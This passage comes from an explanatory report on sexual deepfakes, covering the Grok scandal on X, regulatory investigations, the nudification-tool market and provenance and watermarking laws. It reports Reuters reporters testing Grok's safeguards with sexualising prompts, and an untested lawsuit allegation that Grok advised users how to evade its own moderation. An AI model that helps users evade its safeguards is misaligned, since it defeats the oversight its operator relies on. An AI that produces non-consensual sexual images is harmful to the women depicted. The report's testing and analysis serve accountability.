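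Reuters then tested whether the restrictions worked. Nine of its reporters gave the Grok chatbot fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, they got sexualised pictures from 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of these, they had described the subject as vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the picture would be used to degrade the person. When they repeated the test on 27 and 28 January, 29 of 43 prompts succeeded, a fall from 82 to 67 per cent. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed something or the difference was chance.

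By then, however, the public Grok account had largely stopped producing such pictures. X had closed the route visible to journalists and regulators, but the same company's chatbot still produced the images in private. This reduced the harm, because private images would not have reached Ruth's followers automatically, but her former colleague could have saved one and posted it himself.

There is less evidence about later months. In September, *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had found Grok still generating banned material. Virginia's investigators also found that the chatbot had sometimes advised users on how to get around its moderation, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States Over Grok AI*. That claim comes from a lawsuit, and no court has tested it.

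### Who was to blame

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February. They allege that the companies deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users and misled consumers about its safety. X responded the same day through its Safety account that "protecting children is non-negotiable". It blamed people who had deliberately violated the terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The company said it had acted promptly and that classifiers now screened each prompt before generation and each picture afterwards. In July, xAI had sued a user whom it accused of generating child abuse imagery.

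X's explanation doesn't account for much of what people saw in their feeds. Requests like "put her in a bikini" didn't circumvent any filter, because X banned those edits only on 14 January, about three weeks after the feature appeared. Some users probably did try hard to defeat the filters, particularly to get explicit pictures of children.

xAI also appears to have put little effort into safety before the scandal. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She contrasts this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year. Team size is a crude measure, because engineers elsewhere in the company may have worked on filters too, but even a small team could have anticipated requests to undress people.

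X says it reports abuse to the authorities. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the Oregon complaint, xAI sent more than 135,000 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation, but fewer than 13,500 initially contained enough information to act on. If that is right, the company detected a great deal of suspected abuse but usually left details the police needed, such as location, out of its first reports.

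### The British and European investigations

Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect people in Britain from illegal content. It examined how X had assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how moderators decided on those reports. In its update of 14 October 2026, Ofcom said it had gathered extensive evidence and would now determine whether X had complied. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to think X failed to comply, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before the final decision. Ofcom (2026) proposed faster removal of intimate images in late November but did not announce a decision about X at that time.

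The investigation does not cover images made in the standalone Grok service, because of gaps in how the Act treats chatbots. Ofcom could only press xAI, now called SpaceXAI, for changes to it. Ofcom reports that the company agreed in January to stop people generating or viewing images of real people in revealing clothing. Reuters' results from the end of that month suggest the restriction did not work reliably at first. For users with British internet addresses, SpaceXAI later also blocked pornographic images and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations.

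The European Commission began its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the risks "seem to have materialised". The Commission is investigating whether X assessed them properly and whether it submitted a risk report before adding Grok's functions to the platform. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and argues that the law required X to include it. X may reply that Grok is a separate service, and the Commission's decision could settle how far a platform can use that argument.

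The Commission had earlier ordered X to keep its internal records on Grok until at least the end of 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk's Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026). It also reserved the right to impose interim measures if X did not make meaningful changes, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*. Vergnolle still treated the investigation as open on 3 December 2026, the day after the EU's ban on nudification systems took effect. That same day, inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* listed every fine under the Act. The Commission had fined X only once, imposing €120 million in December 2025, before the Grok scandal, for breaching transparency rules.

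Neither regulator had reached a verdict after more than ten months, though X and xAI introduced their main restrictions within weeks. Governments, journalists and regulators were all pressing the companies at the time, so it is hard to say whose pressure mattered most.

### Do access controls fail, or do companies fail to maintain them?

In its January tests, Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined to make the pictures. This is good evidence that xAI could have prevented much of the abuse with existing technology, and that the failure was mostly one of maintenance.

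The test was easy for the rivals, though, because many of the prompts stated that the subject had not consented. A user who doesn't mention this is harder to stop. The other companies' safeguards were better than Grok's but still let some deepfakes through. In December 2025, shortly before the Grok scandal, WIRED reported that people were using Gemini and ChatGPT to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures, and its reporters did the same with simple prompts.

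The Swift case supports the same conclusion. People seem to have found gaps in Microsoft's filters, and the company then closed those gaps. Access controls on a closed model need this continual repair, and they can reduce abuse considerably if the company maintains them. Open models can't be repaired this way, so Grok's failure is a weak argument for giving up on closed ones.

It is a stronger argument against leaving the maintenance to each company's discretion. Careful companies have to check requests and end up annoying legitimate users, while a careless one can attract the customers they turn away. Someone looking for a sexual deepfake needs only one service that will make it. The refusals by ChatGPT and Gemini did not protect Ruth, because her former colleague tried Grok.

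## The supply of nudification tools and attempts to cut it off

By 2026, people could get a sexual deepfake by running an open model at home, asking a stranger on a forum, or uploading a photograph to a nudification website and paying a few cents. Companies and governments had tried to close these routes, mostly through intermediaries such as model hosts and app stores. On 2 December 2026, the European Union banned nudification tools.

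### Who makes sexual deepfakes now

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a 4chan board where users post someone's photograph and ask for a sexual version. They collected 41 days of threads, from 27 January to 8 March 2026, and used software to pick out 24,105 sexual deepfakes, of which 15,902 were images and 8,203 were videos. Most of the videos lasted five to eight seconds.

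The person shown was not a celebrity in 55.8 per cent of the items and 60.3 per cent of the videos. The study counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity, so the others were largely private people. These figures are approximate because the software used to identify celebrities correctly classified only 88 of 100 test images.

Cui and colleagues compare the 55.8 per cent with 4.7 per cent in earlier research. This exaggerates the change, because the earlier figure came from venues restricted to celebrities, such as MrDeepFakes, while this board accepts requests for anybody. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) studied a recurring thread on a different 4chan board and counted 6,098 posts requesting celebrities and only 190 requesting private individuals. Their software analysed only text, so it would have missed requests that consisted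 of little more than a photograph. Still, the choice of venue clearly matters, and neither study tracked a single venue before and after open generators appeared. Private people have probably become more common targets, since a single photograph is now enough, but the size of the shift is unknown.

Detection software attributed most of the videos and fully generated images on the board to open models. It attributed about 42 per cent of those images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15 per cent to Flux, a newer open generator. It attributed 66.5 per cent of the videos to Wan, an open video model. Wan's developers say they filtered inappropriate material out of its training data, but users have fine-tuned it to produce sexual content. The image figures leave out 2,363 photographs in which only the clothing was altered. Ruth's former colleague would most likely want this kind of picture, but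 the software can't reliably tell which model made such edits.

Cui and colleagues identified 61 unusually active producers who posted under a name and contributed at least five items each. Together they posted 4,981 items, about a fifth of the total, and the busiest posted 780. Nearly 91 per cent of all posts were anonymous, so the study cannot show how the other four-fifths was divided among users. The named producers also influenced other users. Requests rose when the busiest one opened a new thread, and 17 of the 61 gave technical advice. Some producers accepted only requests for people the requester knew, and asked for the woman's name and her relationship to him.

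The researchers counted 16,876 requests on the board, three-quarters of them for deepfakes of private people, and matched only 22.6 per cent of the requests to a result. The share that were fulfilled is probably higher, because the matching relied on face recognition. The number of requests suggests that, even with open models available, many people still lacked the skill, hardware or patience to make deepfakes themselves.

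Medeiros and colleagues analysed 282,154 posts from the 4chan thread they studied, made between June and November 2025, and found that three-quarters of the requests for resources were about tools for making images independently. Among the named users, 71 began posting deepfakes after first taking part in some other way, and 40 of those had previously been in contact with someone who shared guides or answered questions. This doesn't prove that the contact led them to make deepfakes, since people who already meant to make them would also ask for help.

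Commercial services require no learning. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 nudification websites, where customers needed only a photograph and a click. Cui and colleagues cite prices from that study as low as $0.06 an image. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, mapped 181 such sites, which drew an average of more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, according to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026). Not all visitors are customers, but the sites clearly reach far more people than a 4chan board does. The institute's own report, *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), attributes the demand more to a desire for control and power than to sexual gratification, and describes users who post the results publicly to humiliate the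 woman shown.

### Model hosts and payment firms

Hosts such as Civitai and Hugging Face store fine-tuned variants of open models. *Deepfakes on Demand* found a sharp rise in deepfake models on both sites in August 2024, the month Flux came out. About 80 per cent of the models that Civitai labelled "Celebrity" were LoRA files, which are small and easy to share. The study recommended that the hosts enforce their terms more actively.

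In May 2025, Civitai removed models made to depict real people, and payment firms seem to have influenced the decision. 404 Media reported that month that Civitai was losing its card processor over sexual content, and that the company described the ban as a condition of talks with replacements. Payment firms can therefore press a host to do what researchers and victims have only requested. This pressure works less well against services that exist to make sexual deepfakes, because they cannot remove that material and stay in business. They have to find another processor or another way to collect money.

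The ban inconvenienced people on 4chan. One user complained in July that people now had to make private replacements and that he could not find models of two celebrities he wanted. Medeiros and colleagues recorded a brief rise in posts about such resources in July and August, which may reflect displacement from Civitai. But their data begin in June, after the ban, so they could not compare the rise with levels before it.

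Deleted models often survived elsewhere. Cui and colleagues found links on the board they studied to 1,451 models that the publishers described as sexual, and nearly all the links led to a single archive. Almost all the models shared there had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai, and 63 per cent had been deleted from the original site at least once. This is good evidence that deletion does not reliably remove a popular model. The data do not show how many deleted models disappeared, because users could link only to those that survived. They also leave out models that people never made because no large site would host them.

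Removing celebrity models does little for Ruth. Cui and colleagues found 864 sexual models of specific people, and nearly all depicted famous women. Ruth's former colleague would need a general tool that accepts a photograph, and hosts offer those too. Hugging Face lets people run models in the browser through hosted pages called Spaces. Its rules forbid non-consensual sexual imagery, but AI Forensics, a non-profit research group, found that only 3 per cent of the Spaces it examined moderated their own output, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face controls the Spaces it hosts, so it could shut them down or require a filter.

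### App stores, advertising and search

Apple and Google forbid nudification apps, and their bans have changed how such apps present themselves. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, found no apps in either store specifically aimed at making nudes and concluded that the bans had apparently worked. Two months later, the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could digitally undress people. Together they had more than 705 million downloads and an estimated $117 million in revenue, according to Outlook Business' *Apple, Google Under Fire for Hosting AI Apps*.

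The two findings are compatible, because an app can undress people without advertising it. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps marketed as playful photo editors and found that 109 allowed users to make sexual deepfakes (reported in beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026)). So 705 million is not a count of people seeking nudes, since many users presumably wanted harmless edits, such as a friend's face on a film poster.

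App stores remove nudification apps when outsiders report them. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, a follow-up to the January review, says Apple removed 15 apps and Google seven after learning of them. The report also found such apps still available after the earlier review, so removing the reported ones had not kept others out. Store reviewers who read only an app's description will miss a face-swapping app that also makes nudes, so they would have to test it, as the researchers did.

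Advertising has been harder to control. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudification tools on Meta's platforms in 2025. At least 9,156 of them ran after 10 September and promoted only 11 tools. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* notes that Meta had by then blocked searches for some related terms and sued one provider over its advertisements. The problem continued into the next year. Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026) reports that the Tech Transparency Project found 332 advertisements containing child sexual abuse material that Meta had failed to detect, many of them for nudification apps. Meta is paid for these advertisements and can inspect each one before it runs, so it is better placed to stop them than a platform that only hosts users' posts.

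Users also promote these services. On six Reddit forums, Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned a commercial nudification app, and two-thirds contained a referral link. People who share these links typically earn free credits when somebody else signs up or pays. In October 2025, the most-mentioned app changed its terms so that it could end rewards and take back credits. Mentions fell sharply, and most of the later ones were complaints about lost credits. The operator was almost certainly not trying to protect women, but the drop suggests that much of the promotion depended on small rewards.

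YouTube and X sent more than 5.7 million users to nudification apps between December 2025 and March 2026, according to the OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026), a summary of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's research. That is about 1.4 million a month. If this figure is comparable with the 40 million monthly visitors to the 181 sites, most visitors arrived another way.

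Search engines are one such route to nudification tools. Google promised in 2024 to remove links to nudification sites on a large scale or rank them lower, but the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar later found that it was lagging behind, The Fuller Project reports. When Offlimits tried an obvious search term in 2025, Google's first results were pages that reviewed and recommended nudification websites. Removing a site from the results does little if a list of similar sites replaces it.

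### Legal action against operators

San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites in August 2024. By mid-2025, his office said that ten were offline or no longer reachable from California, though a site that blocks Californians can still serve users elsewhere. In October 2025, Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned a leading service from processing personal data, but only that of Italian users, citing the risks to the people depicted and especially to minors (MLex (2025)).

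Lawsuits, bans and removals had little apparent effect on the market as a whole. Indicator found that ten of the leading sites received over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 per cent more than six months earlier. Traffic might have grown faster without these measures, but they had not made the sites hard to find or use. Indicator attributes this partly to mainstream companies, which still supplied the sites with network services and login systems. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph*, based on monitoring from August 2025 to March 2026, likewise describes the services as "tenacious and adaptive" under pressure from regulators and platforms.

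Coordinated pressure might work better than cutting off one service at a time. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps the whole supply chain, from training data and models through search engines and app stores to payment processors. An operator that loses one advertising account can open another, but it would find it much harder to replace its payments, hosting and place in the search results all at once. Private companies have had little reason to coordinate, because each would lose some revenue by acting, while the harm falls on someone else.

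### The European Union's ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduced the ban by amending the AI Act, and the ban applied from 2 December 2026. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, told Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that instead of reprimanding platforms, "we should tackle the technology behind it and ban it".

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new provisions, which prohibit selling, supplying or using an AI system that generates or alters realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. The ban covers images, video and audio, and a parallel provision covers child sexual abuse material.

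A provider breaks the rule if its system is intended to make such material, as a nudification site is. It also breaks the rule if its system lacks adequate safeguards and such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification. The ban can therefore cover a general-purpose image generator whose maker never intended it to undress anyone. Businesses that use someone else's system break the rule only if they use it to make such material.

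The safeguards must "reliably prevent" the material, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and the provider must correct misuse it observes or that people report. According to ComplexDiscovery, the regulation's explanatory notes list refusal training, safe prompt design, output controls and content filtering, but only as examples. Nobody yet knows how often a filter may fail and still count as reliable. Grok's safeguards in January would surely not have qualified, but those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which stopped some requests and missed others, are harder to judge. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027 (The Brussels Times (2026)).

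The wording may also miss many of the images that caused the scandal. It covers "intimate parts" and sexually explicit activities, so it may not prohibit replacing a woman's clothes with a bikini, although such pictures were widespread on X in January. Belén Luna Sanz, a women's rights advocate cited by ComplexDiscovery, also criticizes the requirement that the person be identifiable, which she says sets a higher threshold for protection.

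The ban is hardest to apply to open models. The AI Act exempts much free and open-source software from its duties, but not from its prohibitions, so developers cannot escape the ban just by publishing their weights. Their liability depends mainly on what counts as significant technical modification. If a model produces sexual deepfakes as soon as someone downloads it, its developer could be liable. If users must first fine-tune it themselves, the developer has a good defence. It is less clear what happens when users only need to add a small file that somebody else made. A broad reading of the ban would make developers responsible for changes they cannot control. Under a narrow reading, they could release a filtered model and leave the community to restore the missing capability. The duty to correct misuse is also hard for them to meet, since they cannot recall downloaded copies.

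The ban probably does not apply directly to Ruth's former colleague, because the AI Act's rules for users exclude personal, non-professional activity. The ban is meant to stop him from getting the tool, and if he used it, he would have to be prosecuted under criminal law instead.

Fines for violations can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A nudification service with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000, which it might regard as a business expense. The fines are therefore a bigger threat to large general-purpose providers than to small operators whose entire business is illegal. Regulators' power to take a service off the market matters more against these small operators, if regulators can find them.

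On the afternoon of the first day of the EU ban, Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank, checked the ten most popular nudification sites and found nine still reachable in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). Together the ten had drawn over 38 million visits in October, more than six million from the EU. The only one that appeared to be offline was governed by Estonian law, which fits the pattern of the earlier lawsuits, where authorities had the most influence over operators within their jurisdiction.

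One day is too short to judge the ban, but preparations were poor. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed national regulators to enforce the AI Act 15 months after the deadline, and 11 other countries had made only temporary appointments (UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*). The Commission moved faster on distribution, using the Digital Services Act that same day to ask Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading.

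### Britain's ban and the return to prevention

The British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would make it a criminal offence to supply nudification tools, as IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reported in 2026. The Next Web wrote that Britain planned to have its ban in place by the end of the year. Suppliers could then be prosecuted personally, which is more of a threat to someone running a small service than a fine on a company they can dissolve. The European rule is broader in one respect, because it requires safeguards from companies that never set out to supply such a tool.

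Both approaches work poorly against anonymous operators abroad. British ministers also planned guidance for internet providers on blocking sites that host abusive images and refuse to comply, according to Digital Watch. Blocking could keep out casual visitors, but not people who can disguise their location online.

These laws are a partial return to prevention, four years after Stable Diffusion seemed to have ended it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that removing pictures after the harm and being transparent about them were nowhere near enough, so the law had to prohibit the tools. But the underlying models remain available, and a ban on websites will not stop the 61 named producers on 4chan, who can keep using the files they have.

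The objection is weaker if most people who want a sexual deepfake are unwilling to make it themselves. The thousands of unanswered requests on 4chan, and the tens of millions of visits to sites that do the work for a fee, suggest that they are. If the easiest website to find disappeared, Ruth's former colleague would have to find another, persuade a stranger to help, or learn to run a model at home. He might, because he has a grudge. A teenager acting on impulse is more likely to give up, so even a ban that determined people can evade could be enough to stop him.

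## Provenance records, watermarks and labelling laws

Bans on nudification tools do not cover most deceptive pictures, such as a fake one of a politician taking a bribe or of a flood that never happened. Technology companies and lawmakers have relied mainly on disclosure for these. Generators mark what they make with a provenance record, a watermark or both, and platforms are supposed to read the mark and tell viewers.

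### How a provenance record works

The main standard for provenance records is Content Credentials, which six companies and broadcasters, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) oversees the standard, and people often call the standard C2PA too. The coalition's members include camera makers, news agencies, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

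When OpenAI's Sora finishes a video, its software computes a hash of the file, a short code that, unlike a perceptual hash, changes completely if even one pixel does. The software then writes a statement of the file's origin. The Post found one on a Sora clip that included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". The software adds the hash to the statement, so that nobody can move the statement to another file, and signs both with a private key. Only OpenAI can produce this signature, because only it holds the private key, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The record also contains a certificate from a recognised authority confirming that the key belongs to OpenAI.

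A viewer's software hashes the video again and compares the result with the hash in the record. If they differ, someone has changed the video since OpenAI signed it. The software then checks the signature, which is invalid if anyone has altered the statement, and looks up the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities. Editing programs that support the standard add a new signed statement that refers to the earlier one, so the file can carry a history of its edits.

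A valid provenance record proves that whoever controls the signing key made the statement it contains about that exact file, but the statement may still mislead. A signed news photograph can show a staged scene, and someone can use a signing camera to photograph a deepfake on a screen.

Fortune (2024) calls the records "tamper-evident", which is more accurate than the Post's "tamperproof". Software can detect a change to the record, but anyone can delete the record and leave an ordinary-looking file. People may also do this by accident. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a test in which Sora's download button kept the record, but saving the same video by right-clicking did not.

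### How a watermark works

A watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive when the provenance record is lost. Google's SynthID changes an image in ways that a detector can find but people can't see. Its text version slightly favours certain words when the model has several good options. Both versions bias the output towards a secret pattern, and the detector measures how closely a file matches it.

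Suppose a secret key picks 100 pairs of neighbouring patches in a picture and specifies which patch in each pair should be slightly brighter. In an unmarked picture, about 50 pairs match the key by chance. The generator adjusts the brightness so that each pair has a 70 per cent chance of matching. The detector reports a watermark if at least 65 pairs match.

With that threshold, a platform that checked a million genuine photographs would wrongly flag about 1,800 that reached 65 by chance. The detector would also miss about 12 per cent of marked pictures. Raising the threshold to 75 would cut false positives to fewer than one in a million, but the detector would then miss more than four-fifths of marked pictures.

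Designers can avoid most of this trade-off by checking more pairs. With 400 pairs and a threshold of 250, false positives would again be rarer than one in a million, and the detector would catch nearly every marked picture. But compression, cropping and filters weaken the signal. If heavy editing reduced each pair's chance of matching to 60 per cent, the same detector would find only about one in six marked pictures. SynthID uses trained neural networks instead of a list of patches, but its designers also have to choose a threshold.

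Research on image watermarks generally finds that good ones survive ordinary resizing and compression, but that a skilled and determined person can often remove them or add one to a genuine picture. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, removed the watermarks from five images made by Google's generator and gave them to Google's Gemini chatbot. Gemini recognised all five as AI-generated, though five images are too few to establish a success rate. The hidden watermarks were probably still there for Gemini to detect, since the usual removal tools erase only a visible logo.

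A detected watermark is strong evidence that a particular company's software made or altered a picture, but not that the picture is deceptive. A missing watermark or record doesn't show whether a picture is genuine, because someone may have removed it or the generator may never have added one.

### How many fakes end up with a label

Viewers see a label on a fake only if the generator marks it, the mark survives until the fake reaches a platform, and the platform reads the mark and adds the label. Suppose that generators mark 60 per cent of fakes, half of those marks survive, and platforms label 30 per cent of the fakes whose marks survive. Then only 9 per cent of all fakes carry a label (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09). Even if platforms labelled every fake whose mark survived, only 30 per cent of all fakes would carry a label.

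Audits have measured the last two steps together. In 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Pinterest did best, at 55 per cent. Fortune reported that TikTok had promised in 2024 to label material from other companies' tools if it carried Content Credentials. In the audit, however, TikTok labelled only videos from its own tool.

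That October, the Post posted a single Sora video on eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that it was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see. All eight removed the provenance record. A platform can read the record during upload before discarding it, so it can still label the video. But anyone who saves the video from that platform and posts it elsewhere uploads a file without a record.

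Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second audit in March 2026, which used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The last column of the table assumes that generators mark 60 per cent of all fakes, but neither Indicator nor the Post measured that share.

| Platform | AI items labelled in the March 2026 audit | Share of all fakes labelled, if generators mark 60% |
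|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% | 40% |
| YouTube | about 50% | 30% |
| TikTok | about 33% | 20% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 9% |

These estimates are probably too high, because Indicator made the files with large companies' tools and posted them itself. A deepfake in circulation may pass through several apps before someone posts it.

Much of the loss comes from incompatible formats. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), from a standards body for the news industry, explains that Meta's generator puts a simple tag in a photo's ordinary metadata, while Google's and OpenAI's use C2PA records. Instagram seemed to read only the tag, and LinkedIn seemed to read only the C2PA records. LinkedIn therefore labelled everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, which probably accounts for its 67 per cent. Pinterest read both formats but could not interpret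 Google's more complex records. IPTC recommends that every generator use both formats. This should take little effort, so platforms could probably label most marked files fairly soon if they wanted to.

Increasing the share of fakes that are marked when they are made will be harder. Most of the videos and fully generated images in Cui and colleagues' 4chan study seem to have come from open models, whose users can turn off any separate program that adds a mark.

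### The European Union's rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that offer a generator must mark its output in a form that software can read, and must give people a way to check for the mark. Generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add marks. Businesses and public bodies that use a generator must visibly label the deepfakes they make. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

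The Act is much narrower than the EBU (2026), an alliance of public broadcasters, suggests. The EBU describes it as requiring labels on all AI-generated or modified content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give individuals who post deepfakes on social media as an example of exempt personal use, so Ruth's former colleague has no duty under the Act to label his deepfakes. Companies need not mark minor edits, such as removing red-eye or blurring a face, but they must mark a replaced face or a synthetic copy of someone's voice.

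Platforms that only host other people's material have no duties under Article 50, but the Commission encourages them to preserve marks. The Digital Services Act may still require the largest platforms to act on deceptive fakes as a risk to elections or public debate. Article 50 should increase the share of fakes marked at creation, but it does not directly address the losses that Indicator and the Post found.

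The Act requires marking methods to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as is technically feasible. IPTC points out that no existing technique meets all four requirements. Under a voluntary code of practice published in June 2026, companies that offer generators therefore agree to combine signed metadata with a hidden watermark and to provide free detection. They must also make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that fact-checkers won't have to try each company's in turn. Companies that don't sign can comply in other ways, but must show that their methods are adequate.

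Complete open-source generators must follow Article 50 like any other generator. Developers who publish only a model's weights are exempt, because the Act treats the weights as a component. Anyone who builds a website around those weights has to mark its output. But people who run nudification sites despite a ban are unlikely to obey a labelling rule.

The first draft of the code suggested training open models to produce marks themselves, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. Users would find it harder to remove such a mark than to delete a separate marking program, though fine-tuning might weaken the mark. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, said the second draft needed strengthening in several areas, including open models. In its final guidelines, the Commission only encourages developers of open models to build in marks. Black Forest Labs, which makes Flux, has signed the code's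 section on marking. Stability AI, xAI and Alibaba, the developer of Wan, are not among the section's 95 signatories listed by the European Commission (2026).

### California, China and India

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It covers generators that are accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users. Their developers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer a free public detector. Indicator and WITNESS tested 13 providers soon afterwards, and Indicator reported the results in *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven seemed to have no public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised all the images made by its own generator.

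Assembly Bill 853, which amended the Californian law in 2025, extends it to large platforms from 1 January 2027. They will have to make provenance information "conspicuously available", and must not knowingly strip it from files where keeping it is technically feasible. Sites that host generators, including open models, may not knowingly offer one that fails to add the required disclosures. Developers covered by the Act must also revoke the licence of anyone they know has removed the marking function, although this doesn't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

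China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have applied since 1 September 2025. They require online services to add visible labels to material that could confuse or mislead the public, and hidden labels in the metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label, a check that Article 50 of the EU AI Act leaves voluntary. They must also warn viewers about possible AI material when the uploader declares it or the platform finds other signs of it. The measures apply to services and have no separate rules for model weights, so someone using an open model at home can produce an unmarked picture, though a platform may still label it if it is uploaded.

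India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that let people create synthetic media must label it and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata. Large social networks must ask uploaders whether their material is synthetic, take technical steps to verify the answer, and label the material if it is synthetic. These rules also apply to services, not to the weights of open models. If an uploader lies about a fake that carries no mark, the platform would need software that can recognise it without one.

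### Whether labels change belief or sharing

The Post reports that Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labels effectively informed people that content was fake. In experiments described by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Warnings reduced the video's influence but did not remove it. Some participants who believed the warning still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt.

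Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times as large an effect. The experiment tested headlines rather than videos, but it suggests that people treat a label about how something was made as a judgement on whether it is true.

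In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when only some false headlines carried warnings, people were more likely to believe the others. If AI labels work the same way, a platform that labels a third of its fakes could also make the rest more convincing. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist quoted by IPTC, has raised a similar concern about how inconsistent labels affect trust.

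Outside experiments, few people seem to click on the labels they see. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, users saw labels on more than 360 million items on Facebook alone in 29 days of October 2024. Across all Meta's apps, users interacted with the label on nearly 6 million items, less than 2 per cent of the total. A short label may still inform people who never click on it, so this is weak evidence that labels fail.

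### Sexual deepfakes and the case for authenticating genuine media

A label would help Ruth convince her employer that the picture is fake, but it would do little else for her. It would not make the picture lawful, since the Commission advises platforms to ignore labels when they assess whether material is illegal. The hidden mark would not identify the man who made the picture. For privacy reasons, the Commission tells companies in its guidelines not to process information about a picture's creator for marking and detection. At best, the mark would show which service he used, and the police could ask that company for his account details.

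Provenance records are more promising for proving that footage is genuine than for exposing fakes. A news agency has reason to keep the record attached to its footage, while someone spreading a fake has reason to remove it. Sony, Nikon and the Associated Press belong to the C2PA coalition. A newspaper can check the signature on an agency's photograph before printing it, even if no social network displays the record. This is useful as soon as a few agencies and newspapers adopt the standard, whereas exposing fakes would require cooperation from the makers of nearly every generator.

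But authentication can't prove that something never happened, so no record could have shown that Michal Šimečka had not discussed rigging the Slovak election. Bandara also warned the Post of a "potential dystopia" in which people mistrust every photograph and video until someone proves it is real. Such mistrust would be hardest on witnesses whose phones do not sign their footage, or who are afraid to attach a record to it. In its comments on the second draft of the EU code, WITNESS objected that the section on signed metadata, the most widely applicable marking method, did not acknowledge privacy concerns.

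## How well software and people detect synthetic media

When a file carries no mark, a platform has to judge the picture itself, using trained software or human reviewers. Software works well on fakes from the generators it was trained on, but much worse on many of the fakes that circulate online. Without help, most people do little better than chance at spotting convincing fakes.

### What a detector learns

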